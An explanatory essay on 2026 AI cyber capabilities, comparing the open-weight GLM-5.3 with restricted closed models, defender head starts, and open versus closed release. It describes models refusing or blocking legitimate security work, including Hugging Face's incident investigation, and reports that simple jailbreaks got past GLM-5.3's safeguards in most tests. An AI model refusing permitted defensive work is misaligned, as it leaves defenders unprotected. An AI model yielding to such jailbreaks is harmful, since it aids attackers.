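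Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Z.ai published the model's weights around the end of August. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many competitors would have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, and this open-weight model arrived in about three. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start, but that comparable models "have now arrived".

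Partners therefore had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Suppose a partner found a flaw in someone else's software and reported it that day. If the maintainer took the usual limit of 90 days to release a patch, and an organization took Verizon's median of 43 days to install it, the fix would take 133 days, or 19 weeks. Only flaws found in roughly the first week would be fixed before GLM-5.3 was released. If the maintainer took two weeks, the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws that already had patches, the fix would take about eight weeks, and partners would have until early July to find the flaw. Because 43 days is a median, about half of cases would take longer than these estimates.

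The head start was therefore long enough for a company like Mozilla, which fixes its own code and can quickly send updates to users. But it was too short for much open-source software, where Anthropic's reports had led to few known patches by September. Anthropic had also used up some of the lead before the partner program began, since it had had models of this class since February.

Defenders with access to newer closed models still have an advantage, because GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's later Mythos models are more capable than Mythos Preview. But that advantage is limited to abilities attackers do not yet have. Once attackers can download a model like GLM-5.3, refusing similar help to legitimate defenders provides very little protection.

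### Defenders who could not get help

Restrictions have already hindered some defenders. Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members were only a small fraction of the defenders Anthropic thought would need the best tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate work. Even approved users had trouble with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Security researchers also complained of persistent refusals. The newer model largely fixed these problems for people with Red access. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said it had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort, though his company is an OpenAI partner.

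Safeguards also kept Hugging Face from using an American model to investigate its July break-in, so it had to use GLM-5.2. Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when asked whether this was concerning, Brockman did not answer directly but said it was very important to put such tools in defenders' hands.

In August, Brockman advised security teams to get approved for Daybreak Blue and practice with it before they need it. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position more than it would help a school or small firm that thinks about security only after a break-in, when slow approval does the most harm.

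Access also depends on location. OpenAI plans to extend access abroad through "trusted democratic allies and partners", and Constantin reports that Anthropic has turned away companies controlled from China. Keeping strong models from hostile governments is a reasonable goal, but hospitals and software maintainers in excluded countries also have systems to protect, and some of those maintainers work on code that the rest of the world uses.

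How much defenders lose without the strongest model depends on the task. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company AISLE claimed its own agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Attackers could use those methods too, but restricting Mythos Preview could still hinder them because its largest advance was in building exploits, which mostly helps attackers. In April, thezvi argued that defenders could have used earlier models to find and fix many unknown flaws, while attackers could not have used those models to exploit the same flaws nearly as well. If so, withholding Mythos Preview hindered attackers more than defenders, at least until GLM-5.3 appeared.

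### The case for open models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams instead of being controlled by a few closed-model companies. Many of these defenders are outside the restricted programs. Z.ai also competes with those companies for users, so both sides have a commercial interest in the question.

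Z.ai took precautions before openly releasing GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary measures with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai thus accepted the principle of giving defenders a head start, but two weeks is too short for most of them to use it. That is enough time to test a model and perhaps to warn a few maintainers, but an organization typically takes about three times as long to install a patch.

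Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders. AISI notes that an organization can run one privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Running a model privately is valuable to a security team handling stolen passwords or confidential code. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

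Attackers get the same privacy, permanence and low price. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but it can't monitor copies that other people run. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tests that involved building exploits. Anyone who runs such a model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

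In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for releasing models openly on the grounds that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep attackers in check. By July 2025 he was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. His original argument works best for a bank or a cloud provider, which can search its systems more thoroughly than most criminals can. A school lacks that advantage and depends on others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

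The early record of GLM-5.3 gives some support to developers of open models. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attacks publicly tied to the model by October 6, more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks makes an immediate catastrophe seem less likely, but attackers who run a model privately leave little sign of which model they used. Criminals were already using open-weight models, as in the print-management attacks on schools.

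But releasing a model's weights is much harder to reverse than restricting access to it. Z.ai cannot take GLM-5.3 back from people who have already downloaded it. If Anthropic or OpenAI restricts a model too tightly, the company can approve more users the following week, although it can't undo break-ins that better access might have prevented.
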